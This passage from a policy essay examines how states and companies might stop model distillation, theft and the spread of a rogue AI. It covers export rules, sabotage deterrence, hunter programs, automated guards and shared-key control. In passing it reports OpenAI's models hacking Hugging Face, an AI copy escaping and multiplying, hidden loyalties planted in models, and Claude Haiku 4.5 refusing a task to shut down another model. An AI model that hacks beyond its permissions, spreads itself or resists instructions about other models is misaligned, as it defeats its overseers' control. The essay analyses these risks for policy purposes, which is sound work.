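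*p* > *E* / (*E* + *H*).

If a mistaken warning does a ninth as much harm as a correct one prevents, a 10 per cent chance of being right is enough to justify issuing one. If a mistaken air strike does 99 times as much harm as a correct one prevents, the attacker needs to be more than 99 per cent sure.

A state may retaliate whether or not it is guilty. If retaliation costs *R*, the condition becomes

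*p* > (*E* + *R*) / (*E* + *H*).

Once *R* is as large as *H*, the response is not worthwhile however strong the proof, so a powerful state may go unpunished even when everyone knows what it did.

| Response | Who may act | What AI could add | Reversible? | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared warning | Developers, cloud companies, agencies | Matching patterns across companies | Mostly, apart from damage to reputation | Reasonable suspicion |
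| Refusing cloud service or chips | Providers, by contract; governments, by licence | Checking customers and tracking chips | Yes, apart from lost time | A documented pattern, with a right of appeal |
| Lawsuit or prosecution | The model's owner; prosecutors | Sorting logs, running provenance tests | Partly | More likely than not; beyond reasonable doubt for crimes |
| Sanctions | Governments | Tracing front companies | Slowly | For the US Entity List, reasonable cause based on specific facts |
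| Remote disabling | Whoever runs the service or chips; police with a warrant | Finding and stopping copies within minutes | Yes, if the data survive | Firm identification of the machine |
| Cyberattack | States | Finding flaws, adapting the attack | Partly | Near certainty |
| Physical force | States, within the UN Charter | Choosing targets, predicting damage | No | Near certainty from independent sources, judged by people |

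The entries for lawsuits and sanctions give legal standards. The other standards of proof are judgements about how much harm a mistake would do.

### Warnings and lawsuits

Warnings are easy to issue, and AI could make them more useful by matching suspicious accounts across companies that each see only part of a campaign. American agencies already issue public warnings, such as September's advisory on distillation. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a bill would also have NIST, the American standards agency, write guidance on countering distillation.

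Lawsuits require far more evidence and take much longer. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026) describes two obstacles in American law. Prosecutors can rarely reach foreign suspects under the computer-fraud statute, and a company that sues over trade secrets must link its model's answers to the abilities of a competitor's model. Provenance tests might help establish that link, but a two-year case would end long after the copied model had become obsolete.

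### The Model Theft Act and the Entity List

Governments can impose sanctions without going to court. The main American tool is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Officials can add a company if they have reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that it threatens national security or foreign policy. A committee of agencies can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, so a mistaken listing is hard to correct.

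*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the United States had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for such listings. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, when American officials accused it of helping China's military modernise. The company released GLM-5.3 anyway, so a listing does not necessarily stop a company from building a strong model.

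Two members of Congress, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced a bill in April 2026 that would apply sanctions specifically to distillation. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign organisations that had extracted abilities from closed American models. The department would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", and the President could freeze their American assets. The committee that decides on additions to the Entity List would have to vote on adding offenders, but only for attacks after the first assessment, so the campaigns of 2026 would not require a vote.

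The bill lets officials infer the purpose of a set of queries from their volume, timing and coordination, or from how closely they match another model's development schedule. Developers' detection systems use the same signs, so officials could use a classifier's output as part of the case for freezing a company's assets.

The bill also defines extraction broadly. Breaking a provider's terms of service can count as extraction if those terms forbid using the model's answers to train other models. The rule applies to any foreign person, including a researcher in an allied country. In Taiwan, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reported the objection that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies and change often. Critics want the bill to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, to protect safety research, and to make the government publish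 a summary of the evidence for each accusation. As introduced, the bill would bar the State Department from publishing a developer's confidential information without permission, which could limit such summaries.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which estimates that it would cost $35 million by 2031. The vote was 43–0, and the bill tracker in The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) lists passage by the full House as pending. In June, Huizenga tried to attach the bill to other legislation through an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee. 虎嗅网 reported in July that the House had passed the bill, but this seems to be a mistake, since Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November.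 There is no sign that it had become law by early December.

### Chips and rented computing

Congress is closer to passing new controls on chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 8 December that the annual defence bill includes all three acts and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in exports of advanced AI chips to countries such as China. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips abroad, and the Match Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment. AIAIAI.FYI mentions only these three acts, so it is unclear whether the bill also contains the Model Theft Act.

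Chinese companies had been able to use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule intended to close this gap. Since 19 November 2026, the rule has required exporters to obtain a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. The public can comment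 until 19 January 2027.

Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Training a model on GPT-5's scale with that many would take about seven years at the per-chip speed assumed earlier. Running one instance of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes only sixteen chips, a small fraction of the limit even if they are newer, faster chips. The rule therefore obstructs training frontier models and serving them at large scale, but hardly affects someone running a single copied model in private.

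It also deletes the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and its successor never enforced. The government can still restrict a particular model by direct order, as it did in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers worldwide, including Americans. The shutdown was reversible, and Fable 5 was generally available again by July.

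### China's threatened countermeasures

China's government rejects the premise of these measures. In July, after American officials raised the possibility of investigations and sanctions, its commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened to respond, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). In September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used everywhere, pointed out that some American companies distil Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It also noted that the two countries' leaders had agreed to talks on AI.

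Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported a further protest in October. The ministry's September statement specified no countermeasures, but China has strong ones available. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers worldwide need for magnets and electronics. Such countermeasures are the term *R* in the inequality above, and they may explain why the American government has often accused Chinese laboratories but done little to sanction them.

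The measures can also work against each other. Reuters journalists examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic research into commercial development. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026), which summarises their investigation, describes distillation as a way to improve models with less computing power. Chip controls therefore make copying more attractive, although they also make the copies harder to use.

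### Weights that anyone can download

Enforcement is hardest once someone has published a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies. A built-in off switch would not help, because whoever runs the model chooses the software and can remove any part that checks for permission. American export rules also generally exempt technology that is already public. Punishing the publisher may still discourage future releases.

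Governments can still order websites to remove the file and cloud companies to stop offering the model. Removing it from the main sites would reduce casual use, although determined users would find copies elsewhere. Cloud companies are easier to regulate because they have offices, contracts and paying customers.

The second is chips. Feith (2026) argued for tighter controls in testimony to the Senate banking committee. He estimated that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main supplier, and thought the gap could reach seventeenfold by 2027. If he is right, someone cut off from American chips can still run a published model, but each answer will cost more.

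The third is large-scale service, because a business with many users has to advertise, take payments and rent a lot of hardware. A regulator could require such a business to filter dangerous requests even though the developer no longer can. None of the three would stop a small group that already has the file and enough chips to run it. To keep a dangerous ability away from such a group, governments have to persuade or compel the developer to act before publication.

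### Disabling, hacking and bombing

A service's operator can shut it off immediately, and AI could identify which accounts and machines to shut off faster than people can. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, members of the House proposed letting the US government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Such an order could shut down a developer's own service, but not a copy whose location nobody knows.

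Disabling a copy on someone else's computer requires breaking into that computer. American law forbids companies to do this, even to recover their own property, but the police can do it with a warrant. In 2021 a court allowed the FBI to delete a hacking tool from hundreds of American computers whose owners had not removed it. A similar operation could delete stolen weights from American computers, but an American warrant has no legal force in China.

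Abroad, the remaining option is a state cyberattack, which is hard to confine. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, was designed for one type of industrial equipment but still spread to computers in many other countries. AI could help an attacker design a more precise attack, but it could also help the victim work out who was responsible. Corrupting a training run delays the target by weeks or months, while deleting a stolen file achieves nothing if the thief has an offline backup.

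Physical force has the same weakness, and far worse consequences. The UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Stealing a file is espionage, which states have not traditionally treated as an armed attack. The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The Security Council condemned it, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that it led Iraq to start a larger and more secret weapons programme. A strike on a data centre could similarly push AI work into smaller, hidden sites.

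### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to threaten sabotage so that they rarely have to carry it out. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first by covertly interfering with training, then by open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally by bombing the data centre. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make these steps clear in advance and build data centres far from cities.

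The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question that comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, based on intelligence about what a rival's software may soon be able to do.

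Critics therefore focus on how a state would decide when to act. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress, so a state could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that the threshold for acting is vague and comes too late. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, a state that waits for clear evidence may have no time to respond. He favours an earlier threshold that is easier to see.

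Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states have deterred one another for decades with imprecise thresholds and incomplete intelligence. That is a fair answer for slow-moving disputes, but it is less convincing here because a mistake in either direction could be severe and states might have only weeks to correct it.

The threat of sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does little to deter copying. A large training project is a visible target and its owner has a great deal to lose, but a copied model can survive the loss of any one building. MAIM is most relevant when a major power steals a rival's model and then needs a large data centre to use it.

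### An AI running loose on many machines

Deterrence requires an opponent with something to lose. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer (2025) considers three drastic options for dealing with an uncontrolled AI system that has already spread around the world. He finds that each might fail while causing enormous damage.

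One option is to destroy electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons exploded high above the Earth. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites. The pulse from a burst at that height reaches only the ground within its line of sight, about 2,200 kilometres in every direction, so a worldwide campaign would need many bursts. The pulses could bring down the power grids that hospitals and water systems depend on, while some shielded data centres might keep working. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the launches for an attack.

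Another option is to shut down the internet, which would cut the copies off from one another and from new machines. But the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and engineers designed it to route around failures, so a complete shutdown would need almost all the operators to cooperate. It would also interrupt payments, deliveries and emergency services. Copies already running would keep running, and could spread again when the connections returned.

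The third option is to release specialised AI programs that find and disable the rogue system or occupy the computing power it needs. This would do the least immediate damage and comes closest to using AI to stop the spread of AI. However, it means deliberately releasing another self-spreading program onto other people's computers. These programs might disable machines the rogue system isn't using, prove hard to remove, or be taken over by the rogue system.

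| Option | Main collateral damage | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Power, satellites, medical equipment; risk of nuclear war | Shielded or distant machines survive |
| Internet shutdown | Payments, supplies, emergency communication | Some networks stay up; copies wait |
| Hunter programs | Damage to innocent machines; a second uncontrolled system | The rogue system evades or captures them |

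All three are so destructive that governments would hesitate to use them on uncertain evidence, and the delay would give the copies time to spread. Smaller measures prepared in advance are more promising. For example, cloud companies could agree on how to isolate an infected region, then practise doing it.

### How much to automate

Speed is the main argument for letting AI systems act on their own findings. Suppose an escaped program doubles its number of copies every six hours. If investigators take two days to approve a response, one copy will have become 256. An automatic guard that cut the connection within ten minutes would probably have only one copy to deal with. A theft can also be over within an hour, before many organisations could gather the people authorised to order a shutdown.

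But an automatic system also acts on its false alarms, and an AI inspector could produce ten of these a day in a single data centre. Acting on errors automatically went badly in Australia, where the government automated the recovery of welfare payments. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared people's benefits with an average of their annual income and sent out demands for money that many of them did not owe. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. Anyone could have checked Robodebt's simple calculation, which would not be true of a language model's judgement about a suspicious account.

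A false alarm could start a conflict between states. Attackers usually work through computers they have hijacked in other countries, so an automatic counterattack might hit a hospital in a neutral state. If that state also had an automatic guard, its guard could respond before any official in either country knew what had happened. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A fully automatic system would have removed the few minutes he had to question the warning.

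Accountability also requires a person who can explain the decision and answer for it. European data-protection law generally gives people a right not to face decisions made by a machine alone if the effects are legal or similarly serious. An official who merely approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day formally satisfies such a rule but exercises little judgement. Proper review requires time, access to the underlying evidence and the power to reject the recommendation.

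Anthropic faced this choice when it built Clio, a system for studying how people use its models (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Claude extracts the topic and other features of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. Claude then writes a description of each group that leaves out private details, so analysts can spot patterns without reading individual conversations. In one case, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless on its own, but the accounts used similar prompts.

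Anthropic chose not to connect Clio's findings to automatic enforcement because of the risk of false positives. The findings could prompt an investigation, but a person had to complete it. In a test on about 19,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the pattern of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. That is good enough to direct an analyst's attention, but a ban based on it could affect many innocent people, since a suspicious group may have harmless members.

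Clio is only a partial precedent, because it looked for patterns of use, where a delay of a few days rarely matters. A guard on model weights may have only minutes to act. It could respond in time by imposing a short pause that people review the same day. Such a pause makes *E* small in the inequality at the start, so even a doubtful alarm can justify it. A developer could let its guard slow an unusual transfer, suspend an agent's access to the weights or isolate one of the developer's own servers, provided that the guard cannot delete anything and the pause ends unless a person renews it.

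Outside the developer's own network, AI is better used to speed up the work that comes before a decision. It can assemble the evidence, list innocent explanations, identify everyone a shutdown would affect and draft the warrant. Governments and companies can save more time by deciding in advance who is on call, what evidence each response needs and which foreign officials to contact first.

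## The risk of one actor controlling the system

The owner of a system that finds and disables unauthorised AI models would have the unusual power to police its own competitors. It would need the strongest model to do the job, and it would see rivals' traffic, code and chip records. It could halt their projects or ask a government to do so. Its own model would escape the checks, because nobody else would have a system good enough to carry them out.

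### How enforcement can turn into dominance

A developer that stops others extends its own lead, even if it does not intend to. Suppose the research output of two developers' AI systems doubles every six months, and one developer is three months behind. The follower then produces about 71 per cent as much research as the leader. If the leader halts the follower's work for a year while continuing its own, the gap grows to fifteen months and the follower's output falls to about 18 per cent of the leader's. Even if the leader had a good reason for the halt, the follower will be less able to resist the next one.

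The enforcer will also have a lot of influence over which models count as dangerous and which developers count as secure. A seemingly neutral rule, such as allowing only companies with level 4 security to train frontier models, gives one company a monopoly if no other can afford that security. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the American government might also be able to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce supplies, to reserve so much computing power for a national project that private companies could no longer train frontier models. Lawyers disagree about whether the act permits this.

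Searching for hidden AI projects means matching company registers, payments, job changes and electricity records. The same search, run with a different list of names, finds a newspaper's sources or the organisers of a strike. Governments have misused surveillance tools in this way before. Several that bought the Israeli spyware Pegasus to pursue terrorists and criminals also used it on journalists and opposition politicians.

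Until now, rulers who wanted to misuse such tools have needed many people to help them, and some of those people have refused. The hardliners who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. An AI system might also refuse, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when researchers gave it a task that would shut down another model, but its owner can retrain it to comply.

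Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups focuses on this loss of people's ability to refuse. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could plant hidden loyalties in systems that others rely on. Or a few people could have exclusive use of the most important abilities, such as hacking, strategy and weapons design, and non-proliferation deliberately creates this kind of exclusive use.

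The proposed remedies include rules against AI systems helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent institutions. They also include strong security, since an intruder who can alter a model's weights can change whom it serves. Strong security is compatible with preventing exclusive use, because a developer can keep its weights in one well-guarded place and still let a legislature, a court and a rival agency use the model.

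### When a single copy is enough

In a 2019 article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for accepting very strong monitoring. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have done more good than harm, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would use it whatever the punishment. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that technology will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless governments become far better at preventing it.

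Partial enforcement does little against a danger of this kind. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with it. A catastrophe is then almost certain with 1,000 holders and still 99.3 per cent likely with 500. The chance falls below 10 per cent only if there are ten holders or fewer. Anyone who accepts these assumptions has a reason to extend the monitoring until it covers nearly everyone.

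Bostrom described a world in which every person wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers. He calculated that monitoring everyone in the world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of global economic output. States would also need global governance strong enough to bind them. One sufficiently dominant superpower could provide it for the narrow purpose of preventing devastation. Because nobody can build all this in the days after a dangerous discovery, he considered preparing it in advance and leaving most of it unused.

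His article offers one reason to build the system but does not settle whether the world should build it. He also named the dangers, including a world government that is taken over by a harmful ideology and never permits an alternative. To reduce the risk, he suggested that the system should work only with the permission of several independent parties.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the argument, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Recent experience gives him limited support. Anyone has been able to download a model with strong hacking skills since September 2026, and civilisation has not collapsed, so AI hacking at that level is not a black ball. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic pathogen would be a better candidate.

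The longer monitoring lasts, the more likely it also is to fall into the wrong hands. If a ruthless leader has a 1 per cent chance of gaining control of it each year, the chance is about 5 per cent over five years and about 40 per cent over fifty. An expiry date would therefore remove much of the risk of permanent monitoring, if someone could make the owner respect it.

### Plans to stop everyone else

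In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised an idea he had heard from dozens of people concerned about AI risk. They argued that the first team to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force, for instance by destroying the chips. People in the field call such a decisive step a "pivotal act". Critch agreed that a careless project elsewhere could cause human extinction, but he objected to an AI company planning such an act.

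In his view, the plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. Rival companies hear about it from staff who change jobs. The rivals then fear for their property and safety, and race harder. Inside the company, people who accept such a hostile plan find it hard to trust outsiders and eventually one another. If the team gains a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use that system before rivals can respond.

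Critch wanted humanity to be able to disable hardware in an emergency, but thought institutions with broader consent should control that ability. He suggested that a company could show influential and neutral outsiders what its systems can do, and let them press for regulation. One reader replied that governments had not jointly banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although plagues are easier to understand than AI and far less money is at stake. Another argued that if a company destroyed states' chips, those states would build new factories and treat the company as an enemy. To stop them, the company would have to be stronger than every army, and would in effect become a world government.

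The second reply strengthens Critch's case, but the first identifies its weak point. Members of Congress proposed emergency shutdown powers within weeks of OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face, so demonstrations can prompt legislators to act, although a bill in one country falls far short of an international ban.

### Open models as a check on power

Defenders of open-weight models would rather prevent exclusive control. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in 2023 that strict licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power and probably fail to make anyone safer. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that open release would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies. He also had a commercial interest, since Meta did not want to depend on competitors' models.

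In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide, which illustrates this concern. A hospital running a published model on its own machines would not have been affected.

Even if a newspaper and a state have the same model weights, the state can run far more instances. Open models are therefore a stronger check on any one actor when companies, universities and smaller states also have plenty of computing power. Export controls that keep chips from these groups weaken that check, even if everyone is allowed to download the weights.

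The disagreement with Bostrom depends on how much one copy of a model can do. Mass surveillance or a coup would probably require a lot of AI labour, so having many independent holders is a real obstacle to either. The same model could also make it possible to release a pathogen, which might take only one instance and one success, so each new holder adds to the danger.

### Karnofsky's plan without good actors

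Karnofsky's story assumes that its AI company, Magma, and its monitoring agency, IAIA, are good actors and see each other that way. He called this a relatively rosy starting point, chosen to bring out as many useful strategies as possible, and acknowledged that the two might come to distrust each other. He also expected some people to try to use advanced AI to become permanent rulers of the world. Magma would be well placed to do that if it had bad intentions.

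Parts of the plan do not depend on anyone's motives. A fix for a software flaw protects everyone who installs it, whatever the finder wanted. Outsiders can test published methods for making AI safer. Guarding the weights still makes sense even if the developer is bad, because a thief would be a second dangerous actor with access to the model.

This risk is a bigger problem for the parts of Karnofsky's proposal that rely on discretion. He wanted IAIA to be flexible, with no fixed list of events that would require or permit particular steps. As a last resort, it might recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI through cyberattacks or the threat of military force. Flexibility is an advantage if everyone trusts the agency, but if one member might control it, the others will want written limits, fixed triggers and a way to overrule it.

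### Dividing control

Under any arrangement for sharing control, one member may seize the system and use it against the rest, or the members may fail to agree on a response while a dangerous copy of a model spreads.

| Design | When one member tries to capture it | When action is urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals inspect each other | The other side can object or withdraw; outsiders have no protection | Either side can stall |
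| International agency | Depends on who pays for it, staffs it and supplies its AI | Fast if officials may act alone, slow if members must agree |
| Several keys for each enforcement act | The member needs enough allies to supply the other keys | Fails if too many holders refuse or are out of reach |
| Outputs limited to agreed questions | The member learns little, but can misuse the answers | No delay for listed threats; no answers about new ones |
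| Outside audit of the enforcer | Abuse comes to light, perhaps too late | No delay if the audit follows the action |

States have usually preferred to send their own inspectors. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements, using a database at Uppsala University covering 1959 to 2015. In two-party agreements, 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95 per cent) used the parties' own inspectors. In larger agreements, 53 per cent used the parties' own inspectors, 26 per cent used bodies created by the treaty and 21 per cent used existing outside bodies.

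In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) attribute much of the difference to the number of members. They worked from the same 99 mechanisms but count 33 treaties. Two states can organise inspections of each other, but 191 states form 18,145 pairs. The data record what governments agreed to, which is not always what worked, and many of the mechanisms come from the same few treaties.

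Mutual inspection makes it harder for one side to control the system because neither side is exempt. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side also kept its own satellites and listening posts. All ten clauses in the database that protect such national surveillance from interference, and all seven bans on concealment, come from two-party agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty with many members should also protect national surveillance, which would stop any one member from controlling all the evidence.

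No higher authority can settle disputes between two rivals, though, and either can leave the agreement. The United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Two leading AI powers could also inspect each other faithfully while agreeing to hold everyone else back. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with oversight between a government and an AI laboratory, which they treat as a two-party arrangement. But a laboratory has no way to inspect its government comparable to the Soviet Union's ability to send inspectors to Utah.

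### What an agency can and cannot settle

International bodies matter most when one state accuses another. They carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the Uppsala data, but account for only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms. However, Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to invoke a right to challenge when a great power backs the suspect. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. Since AI inspectors can produce many false alarms, the trigger should do no more than start an inspection.

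An agency would also have trouble staying independent of those it inspects. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so the agency might have to borrow staff from the companies. It would almost certainly need one of their models too. If that model came from a single member state, the others would have to worry from the start about hidden loyalties in it.

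Even an independent agency may lack the power to enforce its findings. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can find a state in breach by majority vote, but only the UN Security Council can impose compulsory measures, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the same five countries as nuclear-weapon states.

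### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. Most of them promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament, and the treaty promotes peaceful nuclear technology. Foley's *Tragedy and Potential* repeats a long-standing complaint that this arrangement locks in a two-tier system of nuclear privilege. The treaty clearly bans the other states from acquiring nuclear weapons but sets no timetable for the five to give theirs up.

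The complaint became harder to answer in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired without a replacement. BASIC's *Broken Promises on Disarmament* (2026) adds that nuclear-armed states continue to modernise their weapons while most of the pressure falls on countries such as Iran and North Korea, and that this imbalance erodes the Non-Proliferation Treaty's authority. Iran's protests are self-serving, since Britain accuses it of failing to cooperate fully with inspectors for more than two decades. But Austria and Mexico, which are not suspected of seeking nuclear weapons, have long made similar criticisms.

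Unequal bargains can still last. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, but American security guarantees also persuaded several allies not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Belfield (2024) proposes a similar exchange for AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would check safeguards and also promote research, access and shared benefits. States could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Chips give such a scheme a good deal of leverage because many steps in making them can each be done by only one to three companies, whereas each item on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

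That leverage would belong mostly to the few countries where those companies operate. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies run frontier training as a joint project, which he thinks could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies. Agreements with adversaries come last in his plan. A country outside the alliance could fairly see this as a repeat of the nuclear treaty's two tiers. To answer that complaint, the leading states would have to accept inspections and limits on their own training, and set dates for keeping their promises.

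The treaty also shows how having many members can lead to deadlock. In May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conference president had produced four compromise drafts. The American delegate blamed Iran. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to wording about Iran's nuclear programme that the United States had apparently insisted on. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also faults the five nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously.

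If each of 191 members has an independent 1 per cent chance of blocking a text, they will all agree only about 15 per cent of the time. The nuclear treaty can continue without agreement because its obligations stay in force between conferences, the next of which is in 2031. An agency that needed unanimous consent to stop an escaped AI system would usually be unable to act.

### How many keys

Requiring several parties to approve each enforcement act lets the designers choose how much of each risk to accept. Suppose there are five key-holders. Each has a 10 per cent chance of backing a wrongful order, and a 20 per cent chance of refusing a justified one or being out of reach. If *c* is the chance that one holder backs a wrongful order, the chance that at least three of the five do so is

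10*c*³(1 − *c*)² + 5*c*⁴(1 − *c*) + *c*⁵,

or about 0.9 per cent. The same formula, with 20 per cent in place of *c*, gives the chance that three refusals block a justified order.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a wrongful order succeeds | Chance that a justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 10% | 20% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
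| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

On both counts, requiring three of five keys is safer than having a single owner. The number of approvals required can also depend on the action. Two might be enough for a pause that ends automatically after a day, while destroying a rival's equipment might require four.

These figures apply only if the holders decide independently. If three of the five always follow the same ally, that ally controls every decision, and the risks return to 10 and 20 per cent. The designers therefore need to choose holders with conflicting interests, which will make some of the refusals more likely.

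Since 1979 cryptographers have known how to split a key so that any three of five holders can rebuild it while any two learn nothing about it. But a split key controls only the shared system. If the strongest member has its own model and hackers, it can attack a rival without the other members' approval, and the split key restrains only the weaker members. The member that hosts the shared system's servers could also seize them. The arrangement works best if no member can act alone, for example because one supplies the model, another the chips and a third the records.

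Preparation can reduce the delay. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Key-holders would need a similar channel, staff on duty at all hours, and practice in reading the evidence.

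### Limited answers and outside audits

If one actor takes control of the system, limiting an inspector to agreed questions reduces what that actor can learn. The actor can still make a false accusation or ignore an ally's violation, so the accused needs access to the evidence and the right to have another inspector repeat the test.

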